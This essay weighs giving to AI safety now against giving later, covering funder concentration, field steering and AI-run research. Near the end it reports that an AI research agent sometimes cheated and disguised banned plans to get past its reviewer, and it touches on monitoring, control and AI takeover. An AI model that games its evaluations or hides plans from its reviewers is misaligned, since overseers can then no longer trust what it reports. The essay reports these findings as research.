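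The example also leaves out the money that growth requires. An organisation that produces five times as much probably spends about five times as much, and later donors have to pay for it. If each unit costs $1 million, a year's delay loses 5.1 units but leaves $5.1 million for other projects. The real loss is about 2.5 units, or 19% of the total, if those projects do half as much good per dollar, and zero if they do as much.

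In 2025 some advocates of early giving, who urge shareholders in AI companies to sell and donate, argued that a donation compounds much as shares do. An organisation that gets money sooner can hire sooner, so it can raise and use more money sooner, and the people it trains go on to train others. On this view a gift can beat even a stock that rises much faster than the market. The comparison is partly right, because an early gift can bring forward everything an organisation does later. But a share can rise without its owner putting in more money, while a growing charity needs larger donations every year. Advocates tend to overlook the good that those later donations could have done elsewhere. The early donor can claim credit for the later work only to the extent that it does more good than that. The argument also starts from successful organisations, but donors have to choose before they know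 which ones will succeed.

### The first grant

An early donor's effect is easiest to see when no one else has yet agreed to pay. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) contrasts start-up investors, who race to back promising companies, with charitable funders, who often play "funder chicken". Each funder waits for another to pay first to save its own money, which delays the project. Manifund reports that its first grant to the research group Timaeus let the work start months earlier. In the 50% growth example, starting three months late reduces total output by about 10%.

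The value of a first grant depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose that if a donor turns down the organisation in that example, there is a 70% chance that another funder steps in at once, a 20% chance that the organisation starts a year late, and a 10% chance that its founders give up. The grant is then worth 0.2 × 5.1 + 0.1 × 13.2, or about 2.3 units, before subtracting what later money could have done elsewhere. More than half of that comes from the 10% chance that the founders give up. These probabilities are invented, but a donor can learn something about the real ones by asking the founders what they will do if they don't get the money.

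Manifund goes further, valuing the first gift to MATS, in hindsight, at orders of magnitude more than an extra gift today. That may be true of MATS, but its first donor could not have known which of several new programmes would grow. Manifund also has an interest in this claim, since it runs a platform where individuals make early grants.

The advantage of giving first is probably shrinking for projects that the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, likes. Advocates of fast giving complain that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision. But Coefficient Giving now decides faster and looks for founders itself, so a small donor who funds one of these projects first may save its founders only a few weeks. The first grant still matters for projects that large funders find too political, odd or small to consider.

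### What money can and cannot hurry

Coefficient Giving thinks money is worth more now than in two years, but does not say how much more. Manifund says organisations need a long time to work out what to do, find something people need, and build trust among their staff and legitimacy with outsiders. Extra money can speed up hiring, but it does much less for legitimacy, because officials and journalists mostly learn whom to trust by dealing with the same people repeatedly.

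Training has its own lead time. A student takes a course, joins a programme such as MATS, finds a job, and can supervise others only after some years of research. Early money should multiply at this step. *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that the number of people applying to be MATS mentors is growing about 50% a year, while the number of researchers the programme places is growing 25%. MATS accepted every mentor applicant in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, so either too few applicants meet its standards or it has too few places. The post blames a shortage of training programmes and of people to found them, though its author runs one. At 25% a year, the number of new researchers placed annually would grow about sixfold in eight years. A tenfold rise over the same period, the low end of what the post hopes for across the field, would need 33% a year.

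A rich later funder can speed work up somewhat by offering salaries that compete with AI companies, paying for far more computing power, and giving a new organisation its whole starting budget at once, as Coefficient Giving did with its $160 million for Resolution. But Manifund estimates that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and the other half from the UK's AI Security Institute. Earlier funders had already paid these people to learn the job, so Resolution could use the grant quickly instead of waiting for someone to train a team.

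Long lead times are also a risk, because AI may arrive before a slow project produces results. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Ord thinks a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value this way, but can still be the best choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternatives. In Forethought's essay, he guesses that a five-to-ten-year project that looked best before allowing for this risk would still be best about half the time. He also adds a point missing from his 2014 essay, that AI safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later. This raises the value of direct work today, in some cases by more than the risk of arriving too late lowers it.

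### Failures and new problems

Many new projects achieve little, but nobody has good figures on how many. Only three of the 70 technical groups in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* had closed, though the list came from web searches in 2025, so it will have missed groups that vanished early. A weak charity can also survive as long as someone funds it. People with experience are more pessimistic. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thought most attempts to found groups in one area of interpretability were doomed. Even *There should be more AI safety orgs* accepts that joining an existing organisation is normally wiser, because new ones may lack money or good early staff.

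A high failure rate is a reason to be careful about new projects, but it does not by itself favour waiting. If three in four fail and produce nothing, expected output falls by three quarters whether they start this year or next, and a year's delay still reduces the remainder by 38%. Waiting helps only if donors get better at telling good projects from bad ones, or if founders get better at running them.

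Growth can also cause harm that a failure rate doesn't measure. One commenter on the founders post spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping to recruit people through workshops on AI risk. The commenter's clearest effect was on a participant who had shown little interest in AI safety and who, a few months later, left an unrelated job to build more capable AI at OpenAI. The commenter still thought the workshops did more good than harm. But if growth sometimes compounds harm, it is worth less than the growth example implies, and a donor will rarely learn of the harm in time to stop giving.

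Each change in AI systems also creates new easy problems. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and researchers can read it for signs of bad intentions. Ord told Wiblin that earlier thinkers would have found this miraculous. Geodesic, founded in 2025, works on monitoring that reasoning, a project no donor could have funded in 2014. In the ten-problem list, a new problem worth 12 can appear after the field has solved the ones worth 10 and 9.

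A donor who comes late to the field can therefore still be early to a particular problem. Another commenter on the founders post argued similarly that a fifth testing company or a fourth interpretability lab would add little, because METR already tests models and Goodfire already does interpretability. The commenter thought the best reason to found an organisation is that everyone else is neglecting the problem.

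## Does early money set the field's direction?

A donor who funds a neglected problem may also change what other people work on. The grant pays a lead researcher, who chooses the methods, trains students and publishes the first results. Those students later run their own groups, job-seekers go where the vacancies are, and other funders look for people who already have staff and a reputation. If this happens often, early grants shape a field beyond the work they pay for, which is a reason to give before the field has settled.

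A simple model shows how much early money could matter. Suppose a new field has one researcher on approach A and one on approach B, and each newcomer joins an approach with a probability equal to its current share of the field. On average, each approach keeps half the field. If a donor pays for a second A researcher at the start, A begins with two thirds and on average keeps two thirds. When the field reaches 1,000 people, A has on average about 167 more researchers than it would have had without the grant. If the donor instead adds one A researcher when each approach already has 50, A has on average about five more.

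The effect depends heavily on how many newcomers copy what is popular. If half of them ignore popularity and split evenly between the approaches, the first grant moves only about ten people by the time the field reaches 1,000. Luck matters too, since even when everyone copies, A ends up as the smaller approach a quarter of the time despite its head start.

Nobody knows how much real researchers and funders copy one another. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund all backed the research nonprofit FAR.AI in 2025. These funders may have followed one another, or each may have decided separately that FAR.AI was good.

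### How much one funder decides

In October 2024, an outside analyst counted about $28 million in technical AI safety grants for that year in the database of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). About $19 million, or 68%, went to evaluations and benchmarks, and funding for other technical work had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The analyst sorted most grants by title alone. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that the total was too low, because the year had two months left and some approved grants were not yet public. The count also missed field-building grants made through a separate programme. But the staff member confirmed that many of the year's technical grants had gone to evaluation projects from a single call for proposals.

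The next call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), was much broader, offering about $40 million across 21 research areas. It starred eight favourites, including experiments on whether models pretend to share their developers' aims during training. Proposals in three areas had to meet a higher standard: new model designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new ways to align AI that far exceeds human abilities. The foundation advised applicants who had a choice to avoid those three. It also admitted that the list favoured subjects its own evaluators knew.

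By 2026 funding had shifted again. Coefficient Giving's largest grant went to Resolution for alignment theory and related experiments, which overlap with the ambitious work that had faced the higher standard a year and a half earlier. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Even the firm part is nearly four times the total the analyst found for 2024. Coefficient Giving announced its 2026 total without a breakdown by research area, but evaluations' share is probably now well under 68%.

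The main funder has changed its priorities twice in two years, which suggests that an early portfolio does not fix a field's direction. The changes also show how much one foundation can shift the field by changing its priorities, and some of this influence is deliberate. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes placements in which trainees pitch neglected research ideas to possible grantees and draft sections of future funding calls.

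Based on estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving's share of the money is falling from about 70% in 2025 to about 56% in 2026. But the other funders are less independent than their separate names suggest. Dustin Moskovitz is one of the initial backers of Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaker. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page, its grants come from $12 million provided by Open Philanthropy, and it considers only researchers nominated by established experts. Coefficient Giving also directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Those donors bring new money, but the same staff advise them on where to give it.

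### Is variety worth buying early?

Critics argue that when one foundation dominates, whatever it declines to fund becomes a gap in the field. By early 2025, Good Ventures had stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and groups close to the online forum LessWrong. One adviser in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round guessed that such groups could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and estimated that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as other applicants to get funded.

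Another critic, who had run an advocacy group that sought money from these funders, counted about three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance. The critic blamed this partly on grantmakers' backgrounds, since the funders' own teams had about four academic types for every political advocate. As a disappointed applicant, the critic is not neutral, and the count does not show what the right ratio would be, but people plausibly find it easier to judge work like their own. Luke Muehlhauser directs Coefficient Giving's AI governance grants. A commenter on his short posts, *lukeprog's quick takes*, accepted that Good Ventures may refuse work that conflicts with its values, but objected that such an important funder should be open about what it refuses.

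Variety is valuable because nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose each approach has a 20% chance of success. If a field funds four instead of one, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 59%, provided each gets enough money for a fair test and their chances are independent. If all four rely on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 20%. So four grants to people who think alike may provide much less variety than they seem to.

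Influence over the field's direction is also cheapest to buy early. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that four people gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, whose staff later joined Resolution. That is less than a thousandth of Resolution's grant.

Open Philanthropy says it funded a variety of approaches early on. Berger and Oehlsen write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious things to fund when it started in 2015. It paid for academic research, new institutions and training, and let grantees choose their own approaches. It funded the groups behind two papers that pointed in opposite directions on whether language models help people make biological weapons. It also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk. This is the foundation's own account, and it chose the examples. The critics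 would add that people can disagree about the size of a risk and still share a view of which risks matter.

### Companies, governments and wrong turns

AI companies employ many safety researchers and choose their topics. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey that Coefficient Giving paid for, lists seven safety groups at Google DeepMind, covering subjects from interpretability to loss of control. Companies can also drop a subject quickly. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years, and disbanded it in May 2024.

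The clearest example of company influence is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), one person's database of events, grants and preprint counts from 2005 to June 2026, lists 25 papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Safety researchers helped develop the method, but research on it grew this much because companies needed it for their products.

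*A Genealogy of AI Safety* also claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is doubtful. The government programmes it lists total about $339 million over all years, and some of that is budgeted for several years ahead. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 alone, which the database leaves out. Still, governments now choose a good deal of research. The UK AI Security Institute has made the first 60 awards from its Alignment Project, which has £27 million from partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

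The field has also changed course several times. Philosophers and mathematicians dominated it at first. From about 2020, more researchers ran experiments on large neural networks, and after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, testing for dangerous capabilities grew quickly. Most of these changes followed advances in AI that safety donors did not control.

A donor can also steer a field the wrong way. In the two-approach model, suppose a donor has a 60% chance of picking the better approach. The 167 people who move then have a 60% chance of ending up in the better place and a 40% chance of ending up in the worse one. On average, the donor gets a fifth of the benefit that someone who knew the answer would get, equivalent to moving 33 people the right way. A donor with no idea which approach is better gains nothing from steering, though the researcher's own work may still be useful. Open Philanthropy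 was close to that position in 2020, when Muehlhauser wrote that he could not tell whether tighter regulation, or faster AI development, would raise or lower the risk.

A donor who waits can better judge which approach to fund but has less influence on the field's direction. Suppose the donor waits until the field has 100 people and by then knows for certain which approach is better. If all newcomers copy others in the field, the late grant moves five people to the better approach, compared with 33 for an early guess. If only half of them copy, the early guess moves about two people and the late grant about one and a half, which is nearly the same. So influence over the field's direction is a strong reason to give early only if researchers and funders mostly follow one another.

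### Three research lines

The case for donor influence is weakest in interpretability. Chris Olah and his colleagues published "Circuits", a founding series of articles, while at OpenAI in 2020, and Anthropic continued the work from 2021. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about 34 papers in 2020 and 657 in 2025, but only about $1 million in grants, and estimates that interpretability gets 37 times as much research attention as that money would predict. This estimate deserves little weight, because the database holds only 79 grants for the whole field, while Coefficient Giving alone made 226 in 2025. Many general grants to research groups also pay for interpretability. The timing is better evidence, since AI companies paid for the founding papers and investors later put $50 million into Goodfire. Donors may have contributed indirectly, because Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017,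 but that money was for OpenAI in general.

Capability evaluations are harder to judge. ARC Evals, which later became METR, started in 2022 and tested GPT-4 before its release. Apollo Research followed in 2023, and the UK and US governments set up their institutes the same year. The database has no grants for evaluations until 2024, then about $97 million over two years, roughly four fifths of it from government bodies in Canada, Australia, the US and the EU. It lists only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, far below the $19 million in the October 2024 count, so it badly understates how much philanthropists gave. The large grants of 2024 still cannot have started evaluations, because two governments were already committed to them. Whoever funded ARC Evals in 2022 has a better claim to having done so. METR refuses money from AI companies, so its early backers were probably philanthropists,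 but the database does not record who they were or how much they gave.

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, had the longest head start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned to it in 2013, seven years before "Circuits". MIRI's budget was at one point about $7.5 million a year, and in the database, funding for the subject runs ahead of published work. This early start and early money were not enough to set the field's direction. Agent foundations shrank rather than becoming one of the largest branches, and in 2024 MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy.

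The database's compiler thinks donors lost interest once researchers could experiment on large language models. The dates fit, but Good Ventures also declined to fund most agent foundations work, so one funder's judgement may have sped up the decline. Theory has since returned to favour. Resolution says that the most advanced AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems, which suggests that new tools did more to revive the subject than the work donors funded a decade earlier.

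### How to tell steering from good timing

A grant steers a field only if the field would have developed differently without it. A small early grant followed by a large research programme is not enough to show this, because the programme might have grown anyway.

The best test would compare projects that narrowly won funding with similar ones that narrowly missed it. If the subjects of the funded projects grew and those of the others did not, the money probably mattered. Funders hold the records needed, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has published a list of the organisations that would have received more if it had given away another $5 million or $10 million. That list is a start, but many of the groups on it got some money anyway, and a few dozen organisations are too few to give a clear answer.

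A second test is to follow the people and ideas. The best candidate for a case where early money steered the field is AI control, which is work on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert the safeguards. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research about $25 million between 2021 and 2023, and the FTX Future Fund added $6.6 million. Redwood had a formal research agenda by 2023, and Coefficient Giving says UK AISI now works on control too. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger said safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

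Berger is judging his own foundation's grants, but he is probably right about Redwood, since donors supplied so much of its early money. Still, others might have studied control without Redwood. Google DeepMind now has a team working on it, and the early grants deserve some credit for that team if it began with Redwood's papers or hired people Redwood had trained. If its researchers reached the same ideas while worrying about their own models, control research would have grown anyway, perhaps a year or two later.

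If a company will need a piece of research for its products, it will probably pay for the work eventually, as happened with RLHF, so a donor can at most bring it forward. When several unconnected groups have already started on the same problem, one more grant is unlikely to change the field's direction. A grant is most likely to do so when no company or government has a reason to pay and only a handful of people are interested. Those projects are also the most likely to produce nothing useful, so the donor needs their own reason to think the idea is right.

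## Will later research money achieve more?

Donors may have lost interest in agent foundations partly because researchers could do more once they had large language models to experiment on. People who expect later money to achieve more think this pattern applies generally. Tools, researchers and the systems available for study keep improving, so a year of research funded in 2030 should produce more knowledge than a year funded now. In the formula for the marginal dollar, they expect A, the usefulness of a unit of work, to rise. It could rise much faster if AI systems take over part of the research.

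### Why a year of research becomes more useful

Early safety researchers had to guess how systems nobody had built would behave, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Researchers can now measure some of that behaviour directly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and exploiting loopholes in a goal. It scored each attempt on public tests, almost all from 2023 or later. A researcher funded in 2021 to make models more honest would first have had to invent a way to measure honesty.

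Published methods accumulate too. The researchers in this study were AI agents, and four other agents surveyed the existing literature for them before they started. In a side experiment on flattery, Chen and colleagues ran the system with and without this survey. The agents closed 29.4% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score with the survey, and 20.7% without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could be luck. But across the whole study, 98% of the methods the agents tried against flattery followed a technique published in 2023, so they did rely on earlier work.

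New researchers can also find supervisors more easily, since MATS now has far more would-be mentors than it accepts.

These gains have to be large to outweigh crowding. If spending triples while capacity doubles and n = 1, the marginal dollar loses a third of its value, and A has to rise by 50% in the same year to offset this. If A rises by 30%, the marginal dollar is worth 87% of what it was. Nobody measures A, so a donor has to judge whether a year of safety research in 2026 was 50% more useful than one in 2025. That seems plausible for research that depends on the newest models and doubtful for most other work.

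The maturity argument is also incomplete, because earlier funders paid for the tests and methods that make today's research productive. A single small donor can wait and benefit from what others build, but if all donors wait, the field does not mature. So the argument works best for a donor whose money would not have paid for such tests and methods anyway.

### MacAskill and Davidson's case for waiting

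In their July 2026 conversation for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that someone who takes transformative AI seriously should expect AI investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times in value, and that markets do not seem to have priced this in. A donor with such investments would give up that growth by donating early.

They also expect an intelligence explosion to last for a limited period in which people can still affect what happens, and they think most philanthropic money should be spent during that period. They therefore don't treat the arrival of very capable AI as a deadline for spending.

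They next argue that charities grow slowly today because they have to find and train people, which is consistent with the shortage of grantmakers and founders in AI safety. If AI systems can replace human workers, a foundation can get more work done by paying for computing time instead of hiring. In the formula, K would then rise steeply and p may fall. However, if everyone wants AI workers at once, the price of computing could rise and reduce these gains.

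When thinking becomes abundant, its price falls relative to things AI cannot quickly produce. MacAskill and Davidson think some institutions, including the patent system, would then stop making sense. Large organisations would adapt slowly, so for a while a quick-moving donor could find what they call "crazy philanthropic bargains". They suggest directing AI researchers towards subjects that improve the world's chances, such as pandemic defence, information security and interpretability. They would fund neglected "armchair" subjects too, including population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. They also discuss how to avoid a world in which only a small elite can get medical, financial and strategic advice from superintelligent AI. A donor might try to prevent this by paying for wider access.

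A column in the Taipei Times (2024) made an early version of the staffing argument, predicting that individuals or very small groups directing AI systems could create whole think tanks and research centres, and that people who were very good at this would become about ten times as productive. On that view, later money does more when it goes to a few skilled people, but donors still need to identify them.

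MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that small donors won't use up the good opportunities available now. According to Manifund, MacAskill thinks these are worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Someone with $20 billion would soon exhaust them, but someone with $50,000 can give it all to something good this year, so they gain much less by waiting for the field's capacity to grow.

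Forethought's summary of the conversation lists other worries. New money could crowd out the donor's. Spending too much too quickly could attract grifters or distort the field, and a richer world might have fewer good things left for a philanthropist to do. Donors who save for a long time can also stop caring about what they meant to fund. A donor can guard against this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution, but then they cannot correct the foundation if the constitution turns out to be wrong.

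MacAskill's most serious worry is about learning from experience. Suppose a foundation wants to find out which kind of safety regulation works. It pays for a trial, watches regulators and companies respond for a year, changes the design and tries again. Three rounds take three years, whether the foundation has ten employees or ten million AI workers. More workers could run several trials at once, but they could not use the first round's results before it ended. If giving well depends on many such rounds, a donor who saves everything until an intelligence explosion lasting a year or two will have time for only one or two.

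According to a Forethought post on whether a shortage of data could slow AI progress, AI companies will likely begin an intelligence explosion without data on most real-world jobs, but by the end of it, AI systems will probably learn from each real-world example at least as efficiently as people do. An AI grantmaker that learned as much from each grant as a person does would still have to wait for the grant to finish.

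### Manifund's reply

In August 2026, Manifund replied that a large donor should give 30–50% of their current budget before the end of 2029, not the 5% it attributes to MacAskill's draft. For a donor with $10 billion, that means giving $3–5 billion instead of $500 million, or about $0.9–1.5 billion a year instead of $150 million. If all of it went to AI safety, one donor following Manifund's advice would each year add the equivalent of about 50–80% of the field's expected 2026 total of $1.8 billion.

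Manifund's reasons for giving now include crowding by other holders of AI shares, the time organisations need to grow, and the practice donors gain. The more donors give now, the more they can look back at what worked and adjust. Manifund's staff doubt that a donor can move quickly from giving small sums to giving huge ones, and cite the billionaire MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who tried. Foundations' current shortage of grantmakers supports this doubt, at least while humans do the grantmaking.

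MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually leave "some aligned AI" to run a foundation. Manifund's reply also objects that giving hundreds of billions of dollars to AI systems and asking them to solve alignment sounds a lot like letting AI take over. Manifund would rather spend the money while people still have power, and scale up the use of AI under human control. The objection is strong when the money is meant to solve alignment, because the donor would be relying on a solution before paying for it. It is weaker if researchers have already solved alignment and the money is for something else, such as biodefence.

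Manifund also lists ways a large donor could spend money today. It expects $20 billion of spending on the 2026 US elections and probably more in 2028, and considers it extremely valuable to have wise leaders in office during an intelligence explosion. It also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, in which chosen individuals make the grants, or buying Hampshire College. These examples show that someone can spend a few hundred million dollars quickly, but they are little evidence that the last of those dollars would do as much good as a dollar saved, which MacAskill disputes.

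Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went further than Manifund. In a passage a commenter quoted under Manifund's post, he argued that anyone expecting an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as fast as possible to make it go well. He wrote that by the time a patient donor acts, the moments of greatest influence will have passed, and either people will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well and money will be plentiful.

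The risk of catastrophe is not enough on its own to justify giving now. If the donor's money really grows tenfold and everything else stays the same, giving now does better only if the chance that the money becomes worthless exceeds 90%. Mowshowitz's other claim, that money will do little even if things go well, matters more, but it applies most to donors who mainly want to prevent disaster. A donor who thinks humanity will probably survive, and that some of the futures in which it does are far better than others, could still find a lot to influence later.

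Investment returns are also likely to be highest when extra donations are least useful. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI advances very fast. In that case the donor's investments grow tenfold, but a marginal dollar does only 5% as much good as it does today, because so many others have become rich too and the big decisions are over. If AI advances slowly, the investments grow by 20% and a marginal dollar does as much good as it does today. Waiting therefore does 10 × 0.05, or 0.5, times as much good as giving now in the fast case and 1.2 times as much in the slow case, an average of 0.85. Multiplying the average growth, 5.6 times, by the average value of a dollar, 0.525, would wrongly suggest that waiting nearly triples the donor's impact. Donors who estimate the returns to AI shares and the future value of giving separately will therefore tend to be too keen on waiting.

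The returns may not come at all. One commenter on Manifund's post objected to arguments that treat high investment returns as known in advance, when they are as hard to predict as the results of giving. If such profits were easy to foresee, the commenter wrote, people should be starting rivals to the trading firm Jane Street. This is a fair objection to anyone who counts on a tenfold gain. MacAskill and Davidson need only think such a gain likely enough to raise the average benefit of waiting, but that average has to account for the field tending to be more crowded with funding in years when investments do well.

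### What AI researchers can do so far

The case for waiting depends heavily on AI doing safety research, and two studies from the summer of 2026 give very different impressions of how close that is. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 to do the research.

For each of their ten kinds of bad behaviour, Chen and colleagues set five agents to work in parallel on a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. If another AI system approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The agents shared their findings and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade them from copying answers from a stronger model or training on test data. After each search, Chen and colleagues checked the leading method on a test the agents had never seen.

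The agents improved the models on all ten problems. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The best methods also beat the untrained model on the hidden tests and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven problems the humans worked on, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to do so. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them.

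This comparison favors the agents, as the study acknowledges. The humans could not test and revise their ideas. The winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception while the human proposals averaged 20%, but that the best AI method did only 20% better than the best human one. At least one person therefore had an idea nearly as good without testing it.

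The agents' fixes may also have made the models less capable, although Anthropic's summary says that they did not. The full report shows that scores on a test of following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check could not reliably detect losses smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so it let these methods through. Even so, the agents' labour was cheap. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than eight hours of one researcher's time, although this leaves out the computing needed for training and scoring.

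They also tried something closer to what AI companies will want. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Its best attempt scored 65% on a simulated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released version. Earlier experiments had similar results. Agents that Anthropic described in April 2026 beat human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reduced several safety failures with very little human involvement.

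All of these problems come with a score that the agents can try to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on questions without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other asked how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is seeing data unlike its training data. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time to answer each question and write a paper. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers as if for the conference.

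The human authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing set-ups and run hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The agents started from sensible ideas, similar to the human authors' first ones, but dropped them after small, weak tests. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the reasons the human authors later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

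Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the same weaknesses appeared. They found no sign that the agents had faked results. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, while Anthropic has an interest in the opposite finding. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this and have published the reviews and, for one of the papers, the detailed logs. Several stronger models have come out since, and they plan to test two of them.

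The two results are compatible because current agents are good at safety research when someone has already decided what counts as success, but poor at deciding that themselves. James Tillman suggests in an essay for Forethought that using far more computing power on a task is likely to help most where progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics or cybersecurity. If he is right, money spent on research by AI agents will first buy a lot of measurable work, which AI companies have the most reason to fund themselves.

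In Manifund's illustration, a donor's money grows tenfold while total funding grows 500-fold. Waiting then does as much good as giving now only if the field's capacity has grown 50-fold, with n = 1, or fivefold, with n = 0.5. As a rough model, suppose AI takes over a share of every researcher's work at almost no cost, and the number of researchers stays the same. Capacity then grows fivefold if AI does 80% of the work and 50-fold if it does 98%. Agents that do all the engineering might get the field to 80% or close to it, depending on how much of a researcher's time goes to engineering. To reach 98%, AI would also have to choose the questions, judge the evidence and abandon dead ends, which the agents in the conference experiment failed to do.

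### Work that cannot wait

Some work has to be done before AI researchers can be useful. Chen and colleagues point out that agents can't measure their progress when a problem is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. Each problem also needs more than one test, because methods tuned on a single test did not carry over to others. People had to check each test by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model answers. Some of the worst failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which makes them slow to measure. A donor who hopes to hire thousands of AI researchers in 2030 therefore has a reason to pay now for the tests those researchers will need.

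Donors also need to know whether AIs that do research are honest. Opus 4.8 tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a lucky score. A few times it disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal such intentions in its written reasoning, which later models may not do. Anthropic has also found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, and a foundation run by AI would be a very large team of agents. Donors need to fund research on monitoring and control before they hand work over to AIs, because otherwise they would have to rely on untested systems to check themselves.

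Extra AI labour also does little to speed up tasks that need a set amount of time, such as earning officials' trust or trialling a new rule. Some influence is lost over time. Staff at AI companies can press their employers for safer practices because the companies need them. They will lose much of that power if AI systems take over their jobs, so money to help them organise is worth much more before that happens.

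MacAskill makes a similar argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which says that people cannot always leave the challenges of such a period to future AI systems and should start preparing now. This conflicts less with his later advice to save than it seems to, because he counts preparation as a separate kind of giving, and often the best kind. The open question between him and Manifund is how much good preparatory work there is to fund. If such projects can absorb only a few hundred million dollars a year, a donor with billions should still save most of their money. A smaller donor can put all of their money into the tests, monitoring and people that AI researchers will depend on.

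## Are salaries, computing power and model access getting more expensive?

The same amount of money may buy more or less safety work next year than it does today. In the formula, this is a change in p, the price of a unit of work. Safety groups spend most of their money on staff and computing power. They also need access to AI companies' models, which money alone often can't buy. Computing is getting much cheaper for teams that only need a good enough model, but much more expensive for teams that need the best one available. Pay has probably gone up for both.

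### Pay

Most of the evidence on pay is anecdotal. In a 2025 online discussion about when shareholders in AI companies should donate, someone who had left AI safety wrote that a lot of nonprofit work in the field paid less than $120,000 a year. They had health costs, planned to raise children in San Francisco, and thought a couple there would need a combined income of at least $350,000. Another participant replied that many competent people would gladly do safety work for under $50,000. One of them had lived on a £10,000 grant for six months and produced what was then the third most upvoted research on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety work.

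Both accounts can be true, because there are many beginners, as the competition for places at MATS shows, but few experienced researchers. The $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their safety researchers would come to $300,000 over a 2,000-hour year, though one-day contracts usually pay more per hour than permanent jobs.

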